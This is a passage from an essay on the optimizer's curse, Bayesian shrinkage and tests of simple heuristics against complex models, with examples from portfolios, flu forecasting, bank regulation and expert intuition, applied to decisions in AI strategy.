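The proof needs no bell curve. Call the chosen option A and the option that is truly best B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, since otherwise B would have been the choice. A's true value is at most as high as B's. Therefore

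(estimate of A − true value of A) ≥ (estimate of B − true value of B)

and the right-hand side averages zero, because B is the same option however the estimates turn out. So the left-hand side must average zero or more.

The overestimate is largest when all the options are worth the same. If one option is far better than the others, people will usually choose it and its estimate will be about right, but the gap has to be large. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that a simulation error had understated the problem. When three options are spaced one standard error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original article, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

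Errors that options share are less harmful. If the researcher is comparing three jobs at the same company and has overrated the company, all three estimates rise together and their ranking doesn't change. In the example with two options, the overestimate disappears if the errors are perfectly correlated.

An inflated estimate can still lead to a good choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though whoever picks it will expect too much from it.

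That optimism matters when the alternative is to keep a rule. Suppose someone considers ten possible exceptions to a rule. Each is worth zero before subtracting the harm from breaking the rule, which is 1 unit, and her estimates have a standard error of 1. Any single exception has only a 16% chance of looking worth more than 1, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%, and if she acts on it, she loses 1 unit. The chance that someone breaks the rule is also 82% if ten colleagues each consider one exception and anyone whose estimate exceeds 1 goes ahead. Even without a selfish motive, people who look hard for justified exceptions will therefore think they have found some when none exist.

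### Uncertain options rise to the top

When some estimates are much less certain than others, the curse changes which option people choose. *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) simulated a charity evaluator ranking 30 programs by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects of all 30 came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimates had a typical error of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" programs and 200 lives for the other 15, which were "speculative".

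A speculative program ranked first in 93% of 10,000 runs, but it usually wasn't the best option. Ignoring the speculative programs and funding the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding whichever program ranked first. The crude rule "consider only options with good evidence" therefore worked much better than comparing expected values at face value.

titotal is careful to say that this depends on the speculative programs being no better on average than the grounded ones. He notes that buying oneself an Xbox is a very well-understood way of saving no lives. He also approves of the charity evaluator GiveWell's decision to keep one fund for programs with a large base of randomized trials behind them. A similar fund for AI strategy would have nothing to spend its money on, since nobody has run randomized trials of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe.

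### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a *prior*, meaning what one would have expected of such an option before analyzing it. In the simplest case, where both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected value is a weighted average:

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = 1 / (1 + (error / prior spread)²)

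The prior spread is the standard deviation of the options' true values, and the error is the standard deviation of the mistakes in estimating them. If the prior spread is 1 and the error is 3, then w = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 1.

Such heavy shrinking follows from the assumptions. If true values rarely go beyond 2 or 3 and errors of 3 are routine, an estimate of 10 almost certainly contains a large upward error. The average true value of all the options that look worth 10 is 1. This average already accounts for the tendency of high estimates to contain upward errors, so choosing the option with the highest corrected value no longer leads to disappointment on average.

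In titotal's simulation, w is 0.8 for grounded programs and 0.2 for speculative ones. After the correction, the evaluator picked a grounded program 90% of the time and the right type of program 75% of the time, and got better results than with any other strategy, including the rule of ignoring speculative programs. Calculation did better than that rule because the evaluator could still pick the occasional speculative program whose estimate remained high enough after shrinking.

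So someone who knows the prior spread and the size of her errors can avoid the curse by calculating properly, without a rule to protect her. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called this solution "rather straightforward", but one of his readers objected that it wasn't obvious which prior to use for this sort of problem.

### When nobody can justify the prior

Suppose a researcher compares an ordinary safety job with an ambitious plan to change a company from within. She estimates the job's value at 3, with an error of 0.5, and the plan's value at 10, with an error of 3. Her prior mean is zero for both. Their corrected values depend on how much she thinks the true values of such options vary.

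| Prior spread | Safety job | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.2 |

The plan is better than the safety job only if the spread is above about 1.9. Someone who believes a few people have enormous influence on how AI turns out will choose a large spread, while someone who thinks most careers make similar, modest differences will choose a small one. They could agree on every estimate and every error and still disagree about what she should do.

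*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former GiveWell analyst who was mainly responsible for its cost-effectiveness models, argues that the Bayesian correction usually fails because people don't have the prior it needs. The correction can work well for an organization with long records of predicted and actual values. Most charitable programs have no such records, and neither do the new causes that interest people worried about the distant future. This makes the correction a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a hard problem with a simple method that needs something people don't have.

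Some people fill the gap by treating every possibility as equally likely. The analyst replies that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". When the researcher tried this earlier for the company's honesty, two equally reasonable ways of dividing up the possibilities gave opposite answers about the job. Karnofsky suggested relying on intuition instead, arguing that the brain draws on far more experience than anyone can write down. The analyst agrees that intuitions deserve weight but doubts that they amount to priors, because a person who had a prior could draw the distribution and do the calculation. That seems a little too strict, since someone can be sure that an estimate of 10 is much too high without knowing whether the right figure is 1 or 3. But if the researcher knows only that much, she cannot say whether the ambitious plan beats the safety job.

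titotal lists further obstacles. The spread of true values is hard to see, because the estimates mix real differences with errors. Nobody observes the errors directly either. If the options share errors, the formula shrinks too much, and if the errors have long tails, it may shrink too little. Each correction needs new guesses, which can themselves be wrong.

titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026) illustrates these obstacles by applying the curse to rankings of threats to human survival, including AI. In its simulation, an analyst estimates the danger from 100 threats and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are typically off by a factor of up to 100 in either direction, a figure based on how widely experts disagree. In the median run, the analyst overestimates the danger from the chosen threat by a factor of about 60,000.

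The result depends heavily on the prior, as titotal acknowledges. titotal assumes that threats follow a power law in which a threat ten times as probable is ten times as rare. Under that law, the true probabilities have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 2 for the errors. Nearly all the difference between a high estimate and a low one is therefore error by assumption. titotal supports the power law by pointing out that earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but concedes that each of these examples covers large and small events of the same type. The dispute is over whether AI is thousands of times more dangerous than a typical threat on the list, and the prior almost rules that out from the start. Still, the warning applies to anyone who came to AI by ranking many possible catastrophes, because the risk at the top of such a list probably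 ranks there partly because of error, even if nobody can say how much.

Some statistical methods correct for selection without a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops corrected confidence intervals for cases where the usual intervals are unreliable, such as estimating the effect of the best policy found in a randomized trial. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to choose an option and another to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that cross-fitting performs best when the options are similar, and that resampling methods often have smaller errors when the options differ moderately. All these methods require outcome data, which AI strategy lacks.

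People can still borrow the idea behind cross-fitting. The curse inflates only the estimate used to make the choice. If someone who took no part in the search values the chosen option independently, her estimate should not be systematically too high. For the ten worthless options, it would average zero, whereas the original averaged 1.54. This works only if she doesn't know the first figure and uses different sources. Otherwise she will repeat the errors that made the option rank first.

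Ben-Haim, an engineer, prefers to drop the prior. In his method, the decision-maker sets the lowest value she could accept and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still reach it. In the simplest version, robustness is the estimate minus that minimum, divided by the error. If the researcher needs at least 1 unit, the safety job scores (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4 and the ambitious plan scores (10 − 1)/3 = 3, so she should take the safety job. If she needs at least 2, the scores are 2 and about 2.7, so she should choose the plan. This replaces one disputed number with another, but she may know her own requirements better than the distribution of everybody's influence on AI. She still needs a rough idea of how large her errors are, and no version of the method protects her against outcomes she hasn't thought of.

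### Is simpler better?

Overfitting and the optimizer's curse both seem to favor simplicity, and Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring information can make people more accurate even when it is free. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) dispute this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They argue that throwing information away is never the best policy, and that simple heuristics succeed because they happen to resemble a sensible prior.

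Their argument starts from ridge regression, a way of fitting weights to pieces of evidence, or *cues*. To predict a soccer match, for example, the cues might be league position, recent goals and home advantage. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors on past matches as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights:

minimize (sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

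When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights closer to zero, which is mathematically the same as the Bayesian correction that pulls estimates toward the prior mean. With a single cue that always favors one team or the other, the ridge weight equals the ordinary weight multiplied by n/(n + θ), where n is the number of past matches. If θ is 10, ridge regression halves the weight when there are 10 past matches and reduces it by only 1% when there are 990. Because the correction shrinks as matches accumulate, nobody has to decide in advance when to switch from a simple method to a complex one.

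Parpart and colleagues then assume that people know which way each cue points but not how strong it is. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights become equal in relative terms, because past matches can no longer distinguish between them. The method then becomes tallying, which counts the cues for each side. They obtain take-the-best from a different prior in a similar way. Heuristics and ordinary regression are therefore at opposite ends of a range of prior strengths.

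In tests of the whole range on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate the strength of heuristics, methods between the two ends predicted best on every set and at every sample size. In a separate analysis of house prices, take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression with 20 training cases and worse with 100.

In the tests on 20 data sets, ordinary regression did better than tallying, which reversed the usual finding. Parpart and colleagues explain that they had given both methods the direction of every cue, so regression couldn't lose some of its accuracy by getting directions wrong, as it usually does. When both methods had to learn the directions from small samples, the simple methods regained their advantage. This matters a great deal for AI strategy because people often disagree about the directions themselves, including whether faster progress now makes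 catastrophe more or less likely. Someone who counts considerations for and against a job has already assumed an answer to that dispute.

The proof that using all the information is best also holds only for a Bayesian whose model and prior are correct. A forecaster with hundreds of past matches can try several values of θ and keep the one that predicts well. The researcher can't do this, so her result depends entirely on the prior, as it did in the table. Parpart and colleagues refute the claim that simplicity helps in itself, but they don't give her a method she can use.

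Modern machine learning provides a more dramatic counterexample to the idea, suggested by the London temperatures, that larger models keep predicting worse. Errors on new cases first fall as a model grows, then rise until it has just enough adjustable numbers to fit every training example exactly. If engineers keep enlarging the model well beyond that point, the errors often fall again, sometimes below those of every smaller model. Researchers call this *double descent*. Very large neural networks can memorize their training data, noise included, and still predict new cases well.

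Suppose a model has two weights that must add up to 10 to fit the only available observation. The pairs 10 and 0, 5 and 5, and 1,000 and −990 all fit, but the last pair would give wild predictions if the next case differed slightly. A common training method starts both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps. It ends at 5 and 5, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Extra weights give the method more ways to fit the data without any weight becoming large. Training can therefore restrain a huge model much as ridge regression does, even without a deliberately added penalty. The bias-variance decomposition still holds for such models, but the number of weights is a poor guide to variance.

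Double descent doesn't justify adding many factors to a strategic estimate. Engineers can test a large network on thousands of new cases to find out whether it has learned something useful. Financial economists can run that kind of test too, yet they still disagree about whether very large models forecast stock returns better than small ones. A strategist who adds twenty factors has no test cases, and nothing in her method keeps the factors' weights small.

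### From restraint to a firm rule

When data are sparse, then, a new estimate should change a decision only a little, whether it came from a hunch or a large model. A firm rule is the extreme case, in which no estimate changes the decision, and the same formula shows when ignoring estimates entirely makes the decision no worse.

Suppose the true values of apparent exceptions to a rule average −2, with a standard deviation of 1, and that estimates of them have an error with a standard deviation of 3. The corrected value of an exception is 0.1 times the estimate, minus 1.8. It is positive only if the estimate is above 18, which is more than six standard deviations above the average estimate and will practically never happen. A perfect Bayesian would keep the rule every time, so she might as well skip the calculation. If the error's standard deviation were 0.5, any estimate above 0.5 would justify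 an exception, and about 1 case in 80 would qualify. She could then reasonably treat the rule as a strong default and examine the rare case that looked good.

The argument fails if exceptions to the rule do neither good nor harm on average. Shrinking a positive estimate toward zero makes it smaller but never negative, so the researcher would still take the job if her only options were to accept or decline. Uncertainty about her estimate is therefore not enough to support her rule. She also needs reason to think that jobs of this kind usually do harm, and a few years of experience with frontier models have not settled whether they do.

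## Tests of simple rules against complex models

In theory, a simple procedure can predict better than a complicated one when data are scarce. Researchers have tested how often this happens by giving both kinds of method the same past cases and scoring their predictions of new ones. The best-known tests come from psychology, investing, public health and bank regulation. They mostly concern heuristics, and only the banking case also involves a firm rule.

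### One reason against many

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team, and has three steps:

1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two things differ.
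3. Choose the one that this cue favors, and ignore the remaining cues.

A cue's validity is its record in past comparisons where it favored one side:

validity = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the method with homelessness in American cities. The cues below are in order of validity, and rent control has a validity of 90%. A 1 means the cue points to more homelessness.

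| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago doesn't, so take-the-best correctly chooses Los Angeles and stops. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so it moves on to vacant homes and correctly chooses Chicago. It wrongly chooses New York over Chicago because New York has rent control.

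Tallying gives every cue the same weight, so it counts the 1s. New York has five and Chicago has four, so tallying makes the same mistake. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, also uses every cue but estimates a separate weight for each one from past cases.

Gigerenzer and colleagues randomly chose half of the 50 cities in their data, used them to order the cues for take-the-best and estimate the regression weights, and then tested each method on pairs of cities from the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best predicted the second half best, even though it looked up fewer than half of the six cues on average.

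Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran the same kind of test on 20 data sets, covering topics including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity and high school dropout rates. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per comparison, while tallying and regression used 7.7. The results appeared in *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. Guessing would have scored 50%. In his review of the book, Jason Collins, who blogs about decision-making, reports that regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75% on the data used to fit the methods. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%, with tallying in between.

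The result surprised people in the field. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that before revealing it, they asked audiences how close take-the-best would come to regression. Experienced decision theorists consistently guessed it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

A further test on German cities suggests why the simple rule of ordering cues by validity did well. The 83 largest cities were described by nine cues, which can be arranged in 362,880 orders. Researchers randomly split the cities in half 100 times. Each time, they found the order that gave the most right answers in one half and tested it on the other. This order predicted worse than the order by validity, which ignores how the cues overlap, because it had partly fitted chance patterns in the first half.

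These results have limits. Regression was given only yes-or-no cues, even where the original data were quantities such as an unemployment rate. Collins reports that the two methods tied at 76% when regression could use the quantities. Only two of the 20 data sets had more than 100 cases, and many had between 10 and 30, where regression is weakest. A Bayesian network, a more elaborate method that estimates how the cues depend on each other, beat take-the-best by about 3 points on average, though it needed days of computing time. Parpart and colleagues, as the previous section described, later got the best predictions on all 20 sets from methods between the simple and complex extremes. So take-the-best can beat ordinary regression on small samples, but that doesn't mean that relying on one reason is better than weighing many.

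### A dispute over what counts as new

Ordinary regression is a fairly weak benchmark. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) compared take-the-best with more powerful methods on the German cities. These were a small neural network, two methods that judged a new case by its similarity to remembered ones, and one that built decision trees. Chater and colleagues concluded that take-the-best did well but not noticeably better than the other methods. It matched or beat them when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities and fell behind with larger training sets.

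Brighton reanalyzed the comparison in 2006 and objected to its scoring. Chater and colleagues had trained each method on some of the cities and then tested it on all of them, so a flexible method could do well by memorizing the cities it had trained on.

The 83 cities form 3,403 possible pairs. If a method trains on 33 cities, its training data includes both populations for about 16% of the pairs. If it trains on 66, the share is 63%. Methods can therefore answer many more pairs without making any inference at the larger sample sizes, which is where the complex methods seemed to outperform the simple ones.

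When Brighton tested the methods only on cities they hadn't seen, take-the-best beat all of its rivals at every sample size, and he found the same was usually true across 20 data sets. Testing on held-out cases is standard in machine learning, and he seems clearly right about the method. But his result covers only the rivals he tried, on small data sets. It doesn't remove the Bayesian network's lead, and it provides little evidence about the far larger networks engineers have built since.

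### Equal shares against optimized portfolios

An investor who divides her money equally among N assets follows the 1/N rule. A fourth-century rabbi gave an early version of it when he advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third on hand.

The modern alternative is mean-variance optimization, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The investor estimates each asset's expected return, how much that return varies and how closely it moves with every other asset's return. She then calculates how to divide her money for the best trade-off between return and risk. This method requires 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50, whereas the 1/N rule requires none.

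*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of monthly returns. Several of the models were designed to cope with errors in the estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on any of three measures. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

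An earlier version of the paper, *1/N* (2006), explains how small errors cause large mistakes. Suppose two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% by mistake. When volatilities are equal, each optimal share is proportional to the asset's own expected return minus the correlation times the other's:

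first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

Dividing each figure by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. To follow the optimizer, she would have to borrow and sell more than five times her wealth in the second asset, then put everything into the first. Errors of this size are common. Even with ten years of data, two such assets would appear to differ by at least 1 percentage point about a quarter of the time.

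DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic optimizing model would need before it could be expected to beat 1/N. With figures typical of American stocks, it needs about 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Gigerenzer made the 6,000-month figure famous as "about five hundred years", though Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the academic record is less clear-cut than this story suggests.

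DeMiguel and colleagues said they used 1/N, an equal split across assets, as a benchmark and were not recommending it. A model that doesn't consistently beat a rule can still beat it on some data sets. In their simulations, optimization was likely to win when there was a long run of data, when there were few assets, and when the best possible portfolio was much better than an equal split.

In reply, Kritzman, Page and Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that optimizers had failed because their expected returns were estimated from short, recent samples, and that optimizers given longer records or merely plausible assumptions do better than 1/N. DeMiguel and colleagues also attributed most of the basic model's failure to errors in expected returns, which partly supports this argument. Curran and Zalla (2020) left out expected returns, used only forecasts of how much assets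 vary and move together, and did better than 1/N when those forecasts were good.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original study with data up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for the basic optimizing model and for 1/N. The first column of figures shows the ratios the optimizing model would have achieved if the returns had been known in advance.

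| Assets | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized from past data | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 American sector funds | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 11 American industry portfolios | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 9 international indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 24 portfolios based mainly on company size and valuation | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

In the first three rows, the optimizer's large advantage disappears once it has to predict. In the last row, it keeps enough of the advantage to do twice as well as 1/N. Across all the models, Gelmini and Uberti found more cases of optimizers beating 1/N than the original study had, which they attributed to more volatile markets. Still, no model won on every data set and every measure.

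Which method does better also depends on the measure. For the same 24 portfolios, Gelmini and Uberti calculated the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in place of the risky one. It was 0.80% a month for 1/N and 0.34% for the optimizer, so the optimizer did worse on this measure despite its higher Sharpe ratio.

The 1/N rule also leaves the split between stocks and bonds to whoever draws up the list of assets. It puts 90% of the money in stocks if the list has nine stock funds and one bond fund, but 50% if it has one of each. The trade magazine Benefits Canada makes the related complaint that simple approaches of this kind fail to use essential investment knowledge.

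### Last week's flu figure

Each week, Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of that week's American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers sifted 50 million search queries, chose 45 variables and combined them in a model trained on data from 2003 to 2007. In the following year, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

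Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more updates, Google closed the service in 2015.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the full record of Google Flu Trends with a rule that predicts this week's flu figure will equal last week's, the latest available from the CDC. The rule has no parameters to estimate. Over more than 400 weeks from 2007 to 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Predicting zero every week would have given an average error of nearly 2 points.

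They give several reasons. Google had trained its model on years in which flu peaked in winter, but swine flu arrived in spring and summer. People also search for flu because they have read about it in the news, so alarming coverage can increase searches even when cases aren't rising. The CDC figure has neither problem, and the simple rule corrects itself each week. A rule that used the figure from a year earlier did badly, with an average error of 0.73.

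But much of the simple rule's success came from having better information. It used the official count from the week before, while Google's original model used only searches. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried a regression that estimated two numbers from the CDC's past figures, and it did about as well as the simple rule. The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. When the researchers reran the test with the first published figures, the average error was 0.24 for the regression, 0.27 for the simple rule and 0.42 for Google's model.

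Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the rule won because it adapts, and that simplicity had little to do with it. Suppose a figure varies around a fixed average with random noise, and the average suddenly jumps by an amount d. A forecaster who knew the old average perfectly but misses the jump will be off by d every week from then on, as well as by the noise. Someone who repeats last week's figure is caught out once. She pays for this by carrying last week's noise into her forecast, which doubles the variance of her errors. Once the jump has passed, the expected squared errors are:

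old average: noise variance + d²

last figure: 2 × noise variance

The last figure is a better forecast than the average if the jump is larger than one standard deviation of the noise, and a worse one if nothing has changed.

Castle adds that the rule fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, last week's figure is always half this week's. Adding the latest weekly rise to the forecast helps, but the forecast is still too low. If cases have gone from 100 to 200, it would be 300, when the true figure is 400. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, in *Reply to commentaries* (2022), tried this version on the flu data and found that it reduced the average error only slightly and made the average percentage error worse. Their result is good evidence about ordinary flu, which rises and falls slowly from week to week, but not about a new virus in its first month.

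Castle also rejects the idea that complex models can't adapt. A highly complex model that combined a smoothing method with a neural network won the M4 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 100,000 time series.

Recent information has also been a good guide in business. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that a past customer would buy again only if she had bought something in the last nine months. This rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27% and 25%. At an online CD shop, the rule and the model were equally accurate.

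### A simple ratio for banks

A bank pays for most of its loans and investments with borrowed money and for the rest with its owners' money, called equity, which absorbs losses. Regulators can measure this cushion in a simple way or a complicated one:

leverage ratio = equity / total assets

risk-weighted ratio = equity / (sum of each asset × its risk weight)

A government bond might have a weight of 0% and a business loan 100%. Large banks can use their own models to set many of the weights, which may require thousands of estimates.

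In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England reported that, among large international banks on the eve of the 2008 financial crisis, the leverage ratio distinguished those that later failed from the survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did. With advice from Bank of England economists, Aikman and colleagues (2021) then built a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that can lead to a verdict at each step. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the tree predicted which banks failed about as well as logistic regression, the usual statistical tool.

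These are tests of prediction, in which the banks could not react to the method. A regulator who sets a minimum ratio turns a predictor into a firm rule, and banks then have a reason to change what the ratio measures. Suppose three banks each have equity of 4, with invented holdings and weights:

| Holdings | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in government bonds (weight 0%), 40 in business loans (100%) | 4% | 10% |
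| 200 in highly rated mortgage securities (20%) | 2% | 10% |
| 100 in business loans (100%) | 4% | 4% |

The bank in the middle row would lose all its equity if its securities fell 2% in value, but it would seem as safe as the bank above it to a regulator who looked only at the risk-weighted ratio. Banks with similar holdings did badly in 2008.

If the regulator looks only at the leverage ratio, the bank in the bottom row seems as safe as the one at the top. Once a minimum leverage ratio of 4% binds, 100 in bonds and 100 in loans each require equity of 4, and the loans pay more interest. The bank can therefore raise its profits by replacing bonds with risky loans without changing its ratio. If it reports the ratio only at the end of each quarter, it can also raise the reported figure by shrinking its balance sheet for a few days around that date.

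Before the crisis, most countries set a minimum for the risk-weighted ratio and none for the leverage ratio, so banks had spent years learning to make the first look good and mostly had no need to bother with the second. The leverage ratio may have been accurate in 2008 partly because it was not a target. If so, it would have become a poorer predictor once regulators started to enforce it. Basel III, the international rules agreed after the crisis, requires banks to meet both ratios. The bank in the middle row would fail a leverage minimum of 3%, and the bank in the bottom row would fail a risk-weighted minimum of 6%, so a regulator who used only one ratio would miss one of them.

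### When the simple rule wins

Four conditions recur in these tests.

| Condition | Why it hurts the complex method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few observations per cue | Its estimates depend heavily on which cases it happened to see | Regression on 25 cities with six cues |
| Low predictability | Noise hides the differences between good and bad weights | Stock returns |
| Correlated cues | It has to separate the effects of things that move together | The two assets with a correlation of 0.99 |
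| A shifting environment | It has learned patterns that no longer hold | Google Flu Trends in 2009 |

The first three conditions come from work on tallying in the 1970s. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that equal weights did well when the cues explained no more than roughly half of the variation in the outcome, when there were roughly ten or fewer objects per cue, and when the cues were correlated. The homelessness data had about eight cities per cue, and only about four in the half used for training, so regression was at a disadvantage.

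No weighted sum can beat take-the-best when the right weight for each cue is greater than those of all the weaker cues combined. If the right weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1, for example, adding them up always gives the same answer as stopping at the first cue that differs. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in 4 of the 20 data sets. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker cues can together outweigh the strongest, and stopping early can reduce accuracy.

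Which simple rule works best also depends on the number of cues. Giving each of 50 cities a different profile takes at least six yes-or-no cues, because five allow only 32 profiles. When there are too few cues to tell the options apart, take-the-best usually beats tallying. Tallying can do better when there are plenty of cues, because the errors of many weak cues can offset one another.

Complex methods did better when the quantity being forecast was stable or data were plentiful. In a survey of economic forecasts from the 1990s, economists did better than simple rules for very stable quantities such as government spending, worse for volatile ones such as interest rates, and about the same for economic growth. Green and Armstrong's 2015 review of 97 published comparisons found that complexity raised forecasting errors by 27% on average, but the M4 result shows that a well-designed complex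 method can win when it has thousands of series to learn from.

The conditions can also favor different rules. Rules that use the latest information suit a shifting environment, but when predictability is low, the latest figure is mostly noise and averaging over a long period works better. Knowing only that a problem is uncertain is therefore not enough to choose between them.

### A target, many cases and a score

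The researchers could find out which method worked better only because they had a known target, such as a homelessness rate or a bank's failure; many cases, usually dozens of objects or hundreds of weeks; and a score that everyone could calculate in the same way, such as the percentage of right answers. Decisions in AI strategy mostly lack these things.

A short run of correct predictions can be weak evidence that a rule works. Allan Lichtman, a historian, predicts American presidential elections by tallying a fixed list of true-or-false statements about the country and the candidates. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite his method as a success for simple heuristics because it had correctly predicted all ten elections since 1984. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting ten in a row, and many people try to forecast elections, so some will have such a record by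 luck. In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost.

Feedback also helps people choose between simple and complex methods. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto (2002), which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants acted as bank consultants and used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. They made 24 judgments without feedback, and then the experimenters began telling them the right answer after each one. For one group, take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time, and for the other, a weighted sum of all the cues did. Nobody told either group which method to use, but with feedback, the first group's choices matched take-the-best more and more often, while the second group's matched it less and less.

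## Studies of when experience can be trusted

The participants in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment learned which method to use because someone told them the right answer after each judgment. Outside the laboratory, people make rules from the outcomes they happen to see, which may be few, late or misleading. Psychologists have studied why experience sometimes produces skill and sometimes only confidence, and management researchers have studied how companies turn experience into rules.

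### Nurses, firefighters and stock traders

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong and Klein had long studied experts who get it right, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

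Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option, though he had expected them to choose between two. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another option only if they couldn't fix it. This worked because burning buildings show signs of danger before they collapse, and the commanders had spent more than a decade learning to recognize those signs.

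Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers who took them through particular cases found a range of cues the nurses relied on. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. New nurses now learn these cues in training.

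Stock traders get feedback every day but can learn almost nothing from it. If public information could predict a stock's rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. The two conditions, feedback and predictable patterns, can therefore fail separately.

| Judgment | Regular cues | Chance to learn them | Deserves trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse on a newborn's infection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
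| A fire commander on an ordinary house fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fire commander on a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage | Probably | No | No |
| A trader on a stock's future price | Almost none | Plenty of feedback | No |

The same person can be skilled at one task and poor at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but bad at spotting signs of fraud. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein describe, found that experienced chess masters, test pilots, accountants and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Large parts of AI strategy resemble the work of the last two groups, because they involve selecting staff and judging other people's intentions.

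People can't tell from how confident they feel whether their judgment can be trusted. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence often depends on how coherent a story is, and a few weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make a story very coherent.

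### Why consistency helps

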